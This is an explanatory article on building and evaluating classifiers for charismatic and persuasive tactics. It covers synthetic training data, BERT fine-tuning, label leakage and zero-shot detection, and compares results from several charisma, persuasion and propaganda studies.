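Human and model-written texts are not hard to tell apart. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that model-written texts closely resemble one another, while human texts vary more. Modzelewski and colleagues also separated human-written from machine-written persuasion using only measurements of style.

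Adding neutral sentences could therefore make things worse if they come from a different source than the charismatic ones. If the neutral sentences come from council minutes and the charismatic ones from ChatGPT, a classifier can get every answer right by detecting machine writing, without learning anything about charisma. In Persuaficial, the benchmark by Modzelewski and colleagues, all of the non-persuasive texts are human-written. This matters less for their own study, because they asked existing models to judge texts from instructions alone. But a classifier trained on the generated persuasive texts and the human non-persuasive ones might learn to detect machine text instead of persuasion.

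Researchers can search for such clues systematically with the method in *UNMASK* (2026). A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a small test that a computer can run, such as "the sentence begins with 'By' and a year". Researchers can then count how often the pattern occurs under each label. If it occurred in 60 per cent of goal sentences and 2 per cent of the others, they would correct this by generating goal sentences without dates and dated sentences without goals.

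Another check is to mask the suspected clue and measure how much the classifier's score changes. Yousefiramandi and Cooney worried that generated patents would repeat the names of their labels. They replaced those names with a placeholder in both training and test texts, and F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.654. The classifier had relied a little on the names, but mostly on other content. A charisma researcher could do the same with the words "confident", "goal" and "duty".

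### Tactics that nobody labelled

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for ambitious goals and it writes, "By next October every home, shop and school in this town will stand behind the barrier." The sentence contains a goal and a three-part list, but its only label is "goal". Training on this example teaches the classifier not to answer "list". In the test, the classifier gets full marks for answering "goal" even though it missed the list, and would be marked wrong for correctly answering "list".

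Models readily add tactics that nobody requested. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the same company gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto contains a three-part list, a tactic the request had not mentioned.

The eight tactics other than lists account for about 95,900 sentences. If 15 per cent of these contained an unrequested list, about 14,400 list labels would be missing, half as many as the corpus has. A classifier that correctly identified every list would then have a measured precision of only 67 per cent. High scores on such a corpus don't rule out missing labels, because a classifier that gives one answer per sentence can learn to ignore lists in sentences about goals.

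The underlying problem is that the label depends on the text's origin instead of its content. Propaganda researchers have the same problem with QProp, a collection of 51,000 news articles that labels every article from a website with a reputation for propaganda as propaganda. Jose and colleagues did not trust these labels, so they had three experts relabel 500 of the articles before using them for training.

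Yousefiramandi and Cooney monitored which labels occur together in real and generated patents. Applied to charisma, their method would start with a sample of real speech in which coders had marked every tactic. For each pair of tactics i and j, r_ij is the share of real sentences that contain both, and s_ij is the share of generated sentences labelled with both. The overall difference is

distance = √( Σ (r_ij − s_ij)² )

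In a corpus with one label per sentence, s_ij is zero for every pair of different tactics. Such a corpus would have no example like the mayor's contrast between paying now and paying later, which also repeats "we can pay".

### How the makers of Persuaficial checked their texts

Persuaficial, a corpus by Modzelewski and colleagues, contains about 65,000 generated texts, roughly 24,000 in English and 41,000 across German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. Four models each rewrote or replaced about 4,100 human passages in four ways, so every passage has 16 machine versions. A random split would leave almost every test text with another version of the same passage in the training data, so a researcher who wanted to train on Persuaficial would have to split it by passage.

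Two annotators practised on 50 of the one-sentence summaries used as starting points for open-ended writing and discussed their decisions. They then judged another 200 independently, and both accepted about 91.2 per cent as factually faithful to the original passage. The two trained annotators who checked the 400 finished English texts also followed written guidelines.

The two checkers worked separately and both had to accept a text for it to pass, so the pass rates (88.2 per cent overall and 97.69 per cent when factual accuracy is left aside) are more informative than a general assurance that someone checked the data. The sample covers less than 2 per cent of the English texts, but if it was random, it is large enough to give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the first rate and 1.5 for the second. At the second rate, about 550 of the 24,000 English texts would fail on persuasion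 or instructions.

However, the annotators had an easier task than charisma coders do. The guidelines required only that a text contain some persuasion, not a particular technique, and the annotators knew that a model had written it to persuade. They also didn't check any texts in the other five languages. In a similar check of the charisma corpus, annotators would have to look for each of the nine tactics separately, and fewer sentences would probably pass.

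### How useful model-written training data is

A corpus can pass every check on individual sentences and still train a poor classifier, because the checks don't measure variety. For example, ten thousand versions of "time is a river" would all get top marks as metaphors. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had a language model rate how well generated patents fitted their labels. Each generator's average rating correlated at 0.58 with the performance of classifiers trained on its patents, which accounts for only about a third of the variation in performance.

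Real examples are hard to replace. Yousefiramandi and Cooney started with 165 real patents, trained classifiers on sets of equal size but different composition, and tested them on other real patents.

| Training data, same total size | F1 |
|---|---|
| Generated texts only | 0.290 |
| The 165 real patents, copied many times | 0.678 |
| Best mixture, 20 to 30% real and the rest generated | 0.704 |

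Copies of 165 real patents were far more useful than thousands of generated texts, and the best mixture was only slightly better than the copies. Without copying, the 165 patents gave an F1 of 0.120. A researcher who compared the mixture only with that figure would have credited the generated texts with a benefit that came mostly from having more text. The result for generated texts alone may be unusually poor, because three of the four kinds of prompt asked for something other than a patent, such as a list of frequently asked questions.

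*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on either human or model-written social media comments, then tested it on a fixed set of human comments. The generated data worked about as well as the human data and often improved results for rare classes. Generated data combined with a small amount of human data worked nearly as well as the full human set. Social media comments are probably easier for a model to imitate than patents, and speeches may be somewhere in between.

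The amount of data matters too. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) compared generated and human-labelled training examples on four tasks, such as recognising sentiment or sarcasm. The two kinds were about equally useful when there were few of them. With more examples, the human-labelled ones kept improving the classifier, while the benefit of the generated ones soon levelled off because they were less varied. In some cases, going from 150 to 200 generated examples lowered performance because the classifier began learning their quirks. If the same holds for charisma, most of the 33,550 metaphors may have added very little.

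A developer can increase variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, but *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* cites evidence that this can make labels less accurate. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded their request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Switching models may not help much either, because Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. Asking about many different subjects is probably more effective than any of these methods, since a metaphor about a hospital budget is unlikely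 to use the same image as one about time.

### A checklist for the next corpus

1. Add neutral sentences from the same models and on the same subjects as the charismatic ones, for example by asking for the mayor's announcement as a clerk would record it.
2. Label every tactic present by asking nine separate yes-or-no questions about each sentence. Two people should do this independently for a random sample. With 400 sentences per tactic, they could estimate an error rate of 10 per cent to within 3 percentage points.
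3. Remove near-duplicates after replacing years, numbers and names with placeholders. This raises the similarity of the bus and truck sentences from 0.82 to 0.91, enough for a limit of 0.90 to catch them if all words have equal weight.
4. Split the remaining sentences by prompt or topic, never at random.
5. Use several generating models, and keep all the sentences from one of them out of the training data. If the classifier does much worse on that model's sentences, it has learned the style of the others.
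6. Keep a test set of human-written sentences that nobody has used to write prompts, train the classifier or choose between versions of it. It has to be large, because a tactic that occurs in 2 per cent of sentences will appear only 100 times in 5,000.

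## Training a classifier to recognise the tactics

Saeid and colleagues trained a classifier on their corpus by fine-tuning BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 to analyse text rather than write it. Google had trained BERT to predict words hidden in ordinary sentences from the words on both sides, which requires a good deal of information about how words relate to one another.

### How BERT labels a sentence

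Suppose the mayor says, "By next October every street in this town will wear a seat belt." The sentence contains an ambitious goal and a metaphor.

A program called a tokenizer first converts the sentence to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer word such as "floodwall" may become "flood" and "wall". The tokenizer also adds a special marker before the sentence.

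BERT then represents each token by a vector, a list of 768 numbers. At the start, the vector for "belt" depends only on the token itself and its place in the sentence, so it contains no hint that the mayor isn't talking about cars. The context comes in over twelve layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the others. The main operation is attention:

new information for token i = Σ_j a_ij × v_j

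Here v_j is a transformed copy of token j's vector, and a_ij is token j's weight in the update of token i. BERT calculates these weights from the tokens' vectors, and they add up to 1 for each token i. If "street" gets a large weight in the update of "belt", the new vector for "belt" will reflect that a street is wearing it, which suggests a metaphor.

The marker at the front has no meaning of its own, but its vector collects information from all the tokens in the same way. During fine-tuning, BERT learns to gather there whatever helps to predict the labels. A new final layer uses this summary vector, h, to calculate one score for each tactic:

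s_k = w_k · h + b_k

The 768 weights in w_k determine how much each number in h counts for or against tactic k, and b_k is a constant. For nine tactics, this layer has 6,921 adjustable numbers, compared with about 110 million in the rest of the model. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all of them.

### One label or several

A score can be any positive or negative number, so the classifier has to convert it into a probability. One common method, softmax, makes the tactics compete for a total of 1:

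p_k = e^(s_k) ÷ Σ_j e^(s_j)

The other, sigmoid, treats each tactic as a separate yes-or-no question:

p_k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s_k))

The choice matters for the mayor's sentence. Take just three of the tactics, and suppose the final layer gives them these scores:

| Tactic | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Ambitious goal | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Rhetorical question | −2.0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

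If the classifier flags every tactic with a probability above 0.5, it flags both the metaphor and the goal with sigmoid, but only the metaphor with softmax, even though their scores are almost equal. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so two of them can't both be above 0.5.

Softmax also does badly on neutral sentences, because it depends only on the differences between scores. If "The council will vote on the flood barrier on Tuesday" scores −2, −3 and −3, all three scores are evidence against a tactic, but softmax still gives the first a probability of 0.58 and flags it. Sigmoid gives 0.12, 0.05 and 0.05, and flags nothing. A developer can keep softmax by adding "no tactic" as a tenth option and training on neutral sentences, but the classifier would still miss the second tactic in a sentence with two.

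### How the classifier learns

Before fine-tuning, the new final layer contains random numbers, so its scores are useless. To improve them, the training program compares each answer with the sentence's label and calculates a loss, which is larger the worse the answer was. With softmax, this is usually

loss = −ln p_correct

If the mayor's sentence has the label "ambitious goal", the loss is −ln 0.45, or 0.80. With sigmoid, the program adds up a loss for every tactic:

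loss = −Σ_k [y_k × ln p_k + (1 − y_k) × ln(1 − p_k)]

Here y_k is 1 if the sentence has label k and 0 if it doesn't. If the sentence has both correct labels, the loss in the example is about 0.23. If it is labelled only as a goal, the loss rises to 3.23, and nearly all of that is a penalty for recognising the metaphor. Sigmoid therefore can't make up for a corpus that has only one label per sentence.

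The program then works out the gradient for each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if the weight increased slightly, and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With softmax, the gradient for a score is p_k − y_k. In the example labelled as a goal, this is 0.55 for metaphor and −0.55 for ambitious goals, so the update lowers the metaphor score and raises the goal score. The learning rate keeps each step small, because a large correction for one sentence could undo what the model has learned from thousands of others.

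### What 98.96 per cent measures

Saeid and colleagues reserved 20 per cent of the sentences for testing. They set aside a tenth of the rest as a validation set to check progress, which left about 89,800 for training. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 and updated the weights with AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's step to its recent gradients.

Training ran for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data, so the model processed about nine million sentences in total. BERT's developers recommended only two to four epochs for fine-tuning. A model that trains on the same sentences 100 times can start to memorise them, which raises the test score if the test set contains near-duplicates.

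The classifier labelled 98.96 per cent of the test sentences correctly. Readers can use the published precision and recall for each tactic to calculate how many mistakes it made.

| Tactic | F1 | Sentences missed | Sentences wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that goals can be met | 0.998 | 2 | 5 |
| Rhetorical question | 0.995 | 1 | 23 |
| Ambitious goals | 0.993 | 1 | 6 |
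| Metaphor or simile | 0.991 | 86 | 37 |
| List or repetition | 0.989 | 57 | 69 |
| Story or anecdote | 0.988 | 14 | 5 |
| Contrast | 0.986 | 37 | 57 |
| Sentiment of the collective | 0.985 | 27 | 35 |
| Moral conviction | 0.983 | 35 | 23 |
| All tactics | 0.990 | 260 | 260 |

The totals for misses and false flags are equal because each mistake counts as both, a miss for one tactic and a false flag for another. This happens when a classifier gives every sentence exactly one label. Saeid and colleagues don't say whether they used softmax or sigmoid, but sigmoid would have made nine separate yes-or-no decisions per sentence, which would almost certainly have left some sentences with no label and others with two.

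The classifier picked the intended tactic out of nine for 98.96 per cent of the test sentences. For ChatGPT's sentences, the intended tactic was the one named in the prompt. Always answering "metaphor" would have scored 27 per cent, so the classifier clearly learned to tell the nine groups apart. But the test couldn't show whether it would find a second tactic in a sentence or recognise that a neutral sentence uses none.

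Ambitious goals and confidence both rank in the top three, which is surprising because a person often needs to know the circumstances to judge whether a goal is ambitious. A classifier that misses only one goal in 529 probably relies on an easier clue, such as the dates in the prompt's examples. The ranking of rhetorical questions is less surprising, since nearly all of them end in a question mark.

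Some of the classifier's apparent errors may result from allowing only one label per sentence. The 23 sentences it wrongly labelled as rhetorical questions could include metaphors or contrasts that ChatGPT had phrased as questions, for which both labels would be correct. Saeid and colleagues attribute the errors to similarities between tactics and to the subjectivity of the labels, and note that human annotators also differ in their interpretations.

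### Classifiers trained on human speeches

Work on automatic coding began several years before ChatGPT. The *DEEPCHARISMA* project ran from April 2017 to August 2018 at Idiap, a Swiss research institute. The University of Lausanne, where Antonakis and his colleagues had developed the hand coding, funded it. The project adapted methods for sorting documents by topic to label texts with the charismatic tactics they use. Its description says that the automatic labels "correlate quite highly" with hand annotations but gives no figure.

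Carron, also at Idiap, then compared several kinds of classifier. The first was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It worked to some extent but left much room for improvement, perhaps because the summary loses information about early words, and a contrast often depends on words near both the start and the end of a sentence. Adding attention, which let the classifier give more weight to relevant words wherever they were, greatly improved the results. Using several sets of attention weights in parallel made no noticeable difference, and BERT was only slightly better than the simple attention model.

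BERT's small advantage is surprising, because it had learned from a huge amount of text before it was trained on any speeches. Noise in the hand-made labels may be the reason. If two trained coders agree only moderately on which sentences contain a tactic, a better model can't match either coder's labels much more closely. Since switching to BERT helped only modestly on this task, the near-perfect score from 2024 is probably due more to the sentences and labels than to the model.

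Carron also worked on *Combating COVID-19 with charisma*, the study of US governors. ASU News' *New study shows how charisma affects politicians’ ability to influence public behavior* (2023) describes the study's algorithm as measuring the extent to which a speech uses charismatic language. Scoring a whole speech is easier than labelling each sentence correctly, because a classifier that misses 30 per cent of the metaphors in every speech will still rank the speeches in roughly the right order. The ranking becomes unreliable if the classifier misses more in some governors' speeches than in others, for instance because some governors prefer farming metaphors that were rare in the training data.

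One way to get such a score is to add up probabilities instead of counting flags, as researchers have done with a later network from this line of work. If three sentences each have a 0.6 probability of containing a metaphor, they count as three metaphors with a threshold of 0.5, but as 1.8 when the probabilities are added up. The sum is the better estimate as long as the probabilities are accurate. The same researchers checked the punctuation of their automatic transcripts by hand, because the network works sentence by sentence and speech has no punctuation to show where sentences end.

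A firmer number for agreement with human coders comes from Tur and colleagues' software, whose scores for Twitter accounts correlated at 0.59 with the average of three coders. This looks close to the 0.64 that the coders reached with one another, but an average of three coders is more reliable than any one of them and therefore easier to agree with. If r is the correlation between two coders, a fourth coder of the same quality should correlate with the average of the other three at

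r ÷ √((1 + 2r) ÷ 3)

With r = 0.64, this is about 0.73. The software did noticeably worse than another person would have, although it was trained on talks and then applied to tweets.

Classifier scores can be useful even when many individual labels are wrong. In *Automatic Machine Coding of Verbal and Nonverbal Charismatic Signaling*, which Laetitia Renier presented in Lausanne in September 2021, machine-coded verbal tactics predicted the social influence of TED talks over and above nonverbal signals and the speakers' attractiveness, so the scores were not pure noise. But a classifier that partly measured something else, such as how polished a talk was, might predict influence just as well.

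A group at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte has trained a separate tool on chief executives' letters to shareholders, speeches and meeting transcripts. According to Covington, in *Beyond the Survey*, it recognises metaphors and rhetorical questions as signs of charismatic leadership, and other behaviours as signs of ethical, transformational or destructive leadership. For destructive leadership, the researchers used emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Swearing was one of the hardest behaviours to classify, because the same word can be abusive or friendly. Some charismatic tactics are ambiguous in the same way. "We will finish this" can be a bold promise or a remark about the agenda, and a classifier that processes one sentence at a time can't distinguish the two.

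### Separate classifiers and whole sentences

Propaganda researchers have published more detail on how to build a classifier from human-written text. Jose and colleagues started from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and kept the six most common of its 18 techniques. These six made up 75 per cent of the marked passages, while some of the others had as few as 15 examples. Their models were versions of RoBERTa-large, a larger model based on BERT and trained on more text.

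Jose and colleagues trained six classifiers, each of which gives a yes-or-no result for one technique. They report that these did significantly better than a single model that handled all the techniques together, but they don't say by how much.

| Technique | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Name-calling | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
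| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The average F1 was 0.82. Even the best of these scores is well below 0.983, the lowest score for charismatic tactics, although RoBERTa-large is a stronger model than the one Saeid and colleagues used. The tasks differ, and generated sentences are probably also easier to classify.

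The F1 score for name-calling, 0.84, is lower than both precision and recall, although F1 for a single class always lies between the two. Each figure is probably an average over two classes, sentences with the technique and sentences without it. If so, the table partly measures how well the classifiers recognise the absence of a technique, and their F1 for finding one could be lower.

Separate classifiers probably helped because the techniques are uncommon. When only a few sentences in a hundred contain an appeal to fear, a model can achieve a low loss by nearly always predicting no. Jose and colleagues therefore used undersampling, which removes some sentences from the larger class. This is simple with one technique, but in a joint model a sentence without an appeal to fear may be a valuable example of name-calling, so removing it helps one label and harms another. Nine separate charisma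 classifiers would avoid this problem but take nine times as much computation as one. A joint model with nine sigmoid outputs needs less computation and can also flag several tactics or none, so it makes sense to try both approaches.

Undersampling has a side effect on the probabilities. Suppose half of the training sentences contain a metaphor but only 10 per cent of sentences in real speeches do. The classifier will then expect metaphors too often. Odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, make the correction easy:

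real odds = reported odds × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.50)

A reported probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by nine gives odds of 1 to 1, so the real probability is only 0.5. To reduce false positives, Jose and colleagues flagged a sentence only if the reported probability was at least 0.90. Under this example's assumptions, a metaphor is more likely than not only above that threshold.

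They also created extra training examples by replacing words with synonyms, substituting words at random and translating sentences into another language and back. Together with undersampling, this raised F1 by about 3 per cent. Charisma researchers would have to use these methods more carefully. If "weakened" replaces "undermined", an insult is still an insult, but a metaphor is lost and the example keeps a label that is now wrong.

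Classifying whole sentences instead of phrases brought a larger gain, raising F1 from 0.30 to 0.82, largely because the task became easier. Suppose annotators marked "pay for the barrier now, or pay for the flood later" and a classifier marked only "pay for the flood later". The classifier's answer would be at least partly wrong when scored by phrase, but correct when scored by sentence. Other systems have scored higher than 0.30 on phrases. Jose and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.62 for the best system in a 2020 competition on the full set of techniques.

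Charisma researchers lose little by classifying whole sentences, because their coders already work sentence by sentence. However, they can't see which words triggered a label or count two metaphors in the same sentence separately. Stories and repetition need a larger unit, and Jose and colleagues suggest using paragraphs for techniques that extend over several sentences.

### Fine-tuned or zero-shot

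A researcher can give a large language model definitions of the nine tactics and ask which ones a sentence contains, instead of training a classifier. This is called zero-shot classification, and it needs no training data.

The evidence conflicts on which approach is more accurate. Jose and colleagues cite three studies from 2024, one by two members of their own team, in which large language models did significantly worse than fine-tuned models at detecting propaganda techniques. By contrast, *Decoding Persuasiveness in Eloquence Competitions* points to the success of language models in identifying political speech and sentiment, and uses one to rate public speaking against criteria drawn partly from interviews with coaches.

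The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. *Decoding Persuasiveness in Eloquence Competitions* cites work on political text by Gilardi and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT against paid crowd workers, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT would have beaten a fine-tuned classifier. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because deciding what a text is about, or whether it is positive, requires less agreement on definitions than deciding whether a phrase counts as loaded language.

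A fine-tuned classifier has an advantage over a zero-shot model because it learns its annotators' habits. If they never marked dead metaphors such as "undermine", it learns not to mark them either. A zero-shot model relies on the prompt and its earlier training for the meaning of "metaphor", so it can lose points for reasonable answers that don't follow a convention missing from the prompt. Adding the annotators' rules for hard cases and a few labelled examples to the prompt should narrow the gap.

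The three unfavourable studies are also about two years old, and language models have improved a lot since then. A current model may well be better than a fine-tuned BERT at recognising tactics that depend on meaning, such as moral conviction, because it knows far more about the world. The 2024 propaganda studies are weak evidence against this possibility.

A researcher can settle the question for a particular project by having people label several hundred real sentences and running both systems on them. What counts is the sentences on which only one system is right. If the zero-shot model alone is right on 40 and the fine-tuned one alone on 25, a standard test gives

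z = (40 − 25) ÷ √(40 + 25) ≈ 1.86

This is just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so a lead of 15 sentences could still be due to chance.

The small model is cheaper when there is a lot of text. To screen a million sentences of 25 tokens each, BERT has to process 25 million tokens. A large model given a zero-shot prompt, with 500 tokens of definitions and 20 sentences per request, has to process 50 million, not counting its answers. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses. If the large model uses 100 billion parameters per token, it needs about 1,800 times as much computation as BERT for this task. For a few hundred speeches, however, the zero-shot approach is probably cheaper overall, because labelling a training set by hand costs far more than the requests.

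A fine-tuned classifier is also more consistent than a hosted language model. As long as nobody changes its weights or software, it will give the same sentence the same probabilities next year. A hosted model may give different answers to the same request, and Jose and colleagues note that such models can change over time, which makes results hard to reproduce. In a study that tracks politicians' rhetoric over several years, the effect of a model change could be mistaken for a change in their rhetoric. Researchers can avoid this by using a saved copy of an open model. A consistent classifier can still be wrong, for example by always labelling opening dates as ambitious goals.

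Large models have the advantage of being able to explain their answers. Asked about the mayor's sentence, a large model can write that streets don't wear seat belts and that the phrase stands for the flood barrier. A person checking the labels can quickly accept or reject that reason. But a plausible reason may not be what led the model to its answer, and *Decoding Persuasiveness in Eloquence Competitions* cites research in which language models had trouble justifying their evaluations of stories.

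BERT can't explain its labels in writing, but its users can inspect how it processes a text. The abstract of a Lausanne talk, *Deep Learning of Charisma*, proposes using attention weights to find which parts of a text lead to which label. A large weight shows that the model used a word, but not that the label depended on it. Deleting the word tests this more directly. If deleting "seat belt" lowers the metaphor probability from 0.95 to 0.10, the label depended on that phrase. If the probability hardly changes, the classifier was responding to something else.

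The two approaches can be combined. A large model can answer nine yes-or-no questions about each of several thousand sentences, people can correct a sample of the answers, and a small classifier with sigmoid outputs can learn from the result. Asking all nine questions would also supply the second and third labels that are missing when each sentence is labelled only with the tactic named in its prompt. Pecher and colleagues' title, *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, suggests a similar division of labour, with large models producing the training data and small ones doing the classification. The small classifier would learn any mistake that the large model makes regularly, such as counting every "we" as the sentiment of the collective, so the corrected sample has to be large enough to reveal such mistakes.

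## Testing the classifier on unfamiliar text

Saeid and colleagues' classifier was 98.96 per cent accurate on sentences that were not in its training data. But those sentences had the same origin as the training data. ChatGPT had written most of them from the same prompts, and every one was labelled with a tactic. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on speeches by people, text from other models, or text in other languages.

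### Why a held-out score doesn't carry over

A classifier learns any pattern that predicts the labels. Suppose 95 per cent of the ambitious goals in ChatGPT's sentences contain a date, and the classifier flags a goal whenever it finds one. It will catch about 95 per cent of the goals in the held-out sentences, because ChatGPT wrote those in the same way. If only 30 per cent of the goals in governors' speeches contain a date, recall will fall to 30 per cent there. The held-out sentences could not have shown this drop.

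Neutral sentences are a separate problem, because the original test contained none. If the classifier assigns a tactic to every sentence, its precision on the standard speech from the hospital experiment can be at most 39 per cent, because at most 16 of the 41 sentences contain one.

The classifier gets even less usable information from text in other languages. Its tokenizer has an English vocabulary and would break most German words into fragments that rarely appeared in BERT's training data. The classifier would still label each German sentence, with no warning that the label may be unreliable.

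Saeid and colleagues named governors' speeches as the next step for their research, but they do not appear to have published such a test since. For *Combating COVID-19 with charisma*, researchers had already scored governors' speeches with an earlier neural network. According to ASU News, there were 350 speeches, from all 50 governors, delivered between February and May 2020. An easy first test would be to run the newer classifier on the same speeches and compare the scores. Strong disagreement would mean that at least one of the systems is wrong, though agreement would not prove either one right, since both could make the same mistakes.

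Classifiers for related tasks vary in how well they handle unfamiliar text, so a charisma classifier could do well or badly on it. Modzelewski and colleagues cite two studies of disinformation, from 2023 and 2025, in which versions of BERT fine-tuned on several datasets did poorly on data from other sources, while large language models given only instructions still did well. Classifiers trained only on generated patents did badly on real ones, but those trained on generated social media comments did about as well as those trained on human ones.

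### Detecting persuasion in six languages

Modzelewski and colleagues tested detection on a large scale with Persuaficial. Some of its machine-written texts paraphrase human passages or rewrite them in an intensified or subtle form, and others are written freely from a summary. The researchers asked whether a text contained any persuasion at all, a broader question than whether it contained a particular tactic.

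GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the four models that had written the texts, also served as zero-shot detectors. Each received a definition of persuasion, a list of six broad strategies such as attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, and one text to judge. The prompt included instructions to be "very conservative" and to answer no when not fully sure.

Every English test set had 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts. The non-persuasive texts were always the same human-written ones, so only the persuasive texts changed. The English texts came from three sources (news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit forum), while German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian each had one source of news articles. The table shows the average change in F1 for English, compared with the human-written persuasive texts.

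| Persuasive texts | Relative change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.7% lower |
| Intensified rewrites | 5.3% higher |
| Free compositions | 9.8% higher |
| Subtle rewrites | 20.4% lower |

These are relative changes, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.60 counts as 20 per cent. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. The average drop there for subtle rewrites, calculated from the published scores, was about 27 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for English news articles. Language therefore made little difference to these detectors, which were all trained on text in many languages.

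### What the F1 scores conceal

Because the non-persuasive texts never changed, it is possible to work out from the scores how many texts each detector flagged. With 500 texts in each half,

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (TP + FP + 500)

where TP is the number of persuasive texts flagged and FP the number of non-persuasive texts flagged. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini had the same F1, 0.8969, on the free compositions of three different models. The likeliest reason is that it flagged all 500 each time, and the formula then gives an FP of 115. With that number fixed, its F1 of 0.7398 on human texts corresponds to 361 flagged texts. The other scores also give whole numbers, as they should if the assumption is right. The same calculation works for the other three detectors.

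| Detector, English news | Non-persuasive texts flagged | Human persuasive texts flagged | Subtle rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

On human texts, all four detectors had an F1 between 0.74 and 0.76, though they made very different mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught the most persuasion but also flagged almost half of the texts that supposedly contained none. GPT-4.1 Mini raised fewer false alarms, but it flagged subtle rewrites only 8 percentage points more often than non-persuasive texts, so it could barely tell them apart. Gemma 3 distinguished the two best, with a gap of 30 percentage points.

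On the human-written Reddit posts, the detectors' F1 scores were between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every post. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly did that, flagging 489 of the 500 persuasive posts and 477 of the 500 non-persuasive ones. The posts come from a forum where people try to change each other's minds, and researchers usually label such posts by whether they succeeded. If these posts were labelled that way, the detectors recognised attempts at persuasion and scored low because some attempts had failed.

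### Why subtle text is harder to detect

Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that models overdo the explicit cues when asked to persuade, which makes the text easy to recognise. Their style measurements fit this account, since the intensified texts contained more superlatives and the subtle ones more uses of "might". But they did not test it directly, for example by removing the superlatives and running the detectors again. Free compositions may also be easier to detect because persuasion fills the whole text, whereas a human passage can contain one loaded phrase among several sentences of plain reporting.

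The drop for subtle rewrites comes partly from the instructions. The writing models were told to make the persuasion harder to detect, and the detectors were told to answer no in doubtful cases. The experiment shows that someone can hide persuasion from a detector with one sentence of instructions, but not that machine-written persuasion is usually hard to detect. The results for free compositions suggest that it isn't.

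Detection rates also depended on which model wrote the text, so a rate measured on one model's writing does not reliably predict the rate for another's. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 93 per cent of the news passages that Gemma 3 had intensified but only 76 per cent of those it had intensified itself. Of the subtle rewrites, it flagged 26 per cent of Gemma's and 35 per cent of Gemini's.

All four models date from December 2024 to April 2025, and two of them are cheaper versions of larger systems. Today's much more capable models would probably catch more of these subtle texts, but they can probably also write subtler ones, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The experiment also didn't include any fine-tuned classifiers.

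A charisma classifier may be working correctly even if it has a low detection rate on subtle persuasion. If a model softens the mayor's appeal into "Towns with barriers tend to have drier winters", the sentence still argues for the flood barrier, but it contains none of the nine tactics, so a perfect tactic classifier would not flag it.

### Errors in classifying propaganda techniques

Jose and colleagues read sentences that their six technique classifiers had flagged. Many of the flags were correct, but the classifiers also consistently made one type of mistake.

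| Classifier | Questionable flag | Probable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | A reporter notes that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless" | An insult, although the writer only quotes it |
| Loaded language | Raw sugar prices are "languishing" at their lowest for years | A vivid verb in a market report |
| Flag-waving | Someone prays for "our state" after an earthquake | "Our" with the name of a community |
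| Appeal to fear | After an earthquake in Anchorage, people wonder when a big one will hit the west coast | A frightening subject |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | An electoral map is among the most gerrymandered | A superlative that may be accurate |
| Doubt | Someone asks whether "they" really deployed something | The form of a question |

The classifiers relied too much on words that often accompany a technique and too little on how the writer used them. A charisma classifier could easily make the same mistake. It might label "Our office closes at five" as expressing the sentiment of the collective because of the word "our". It might also attribute a metaphor to the wrong person. If a journalist reports that the mayor called the barrier a seat belt, the metaphor is the mayor's, so measuring the journalist's style would require removing quotations first.

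The analysis started from flagged sentences, so it shows more about false positives than about misses. Jose and colleagues mention that the doubt classifier needs more examples of doubt expressed as a statement. The system also misses repetition across sentences because they excluded that technique.

Jose and colleagues trained their classifiers on human-written news and tested them on articles by Llama 3.1. Three experts labelled 200 of these articles. Agreement between the classifiers and the experts was substantial for loaded language, moderate for four other techniques and low for doubt, which the researchers then dropped from their analysis.

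This problem was hard to predict from the classifiers' average F1 of 0.82 on held-out news. The difficulty with doubt comes partly from the concept itself, since the experts agreed only moderately about it.

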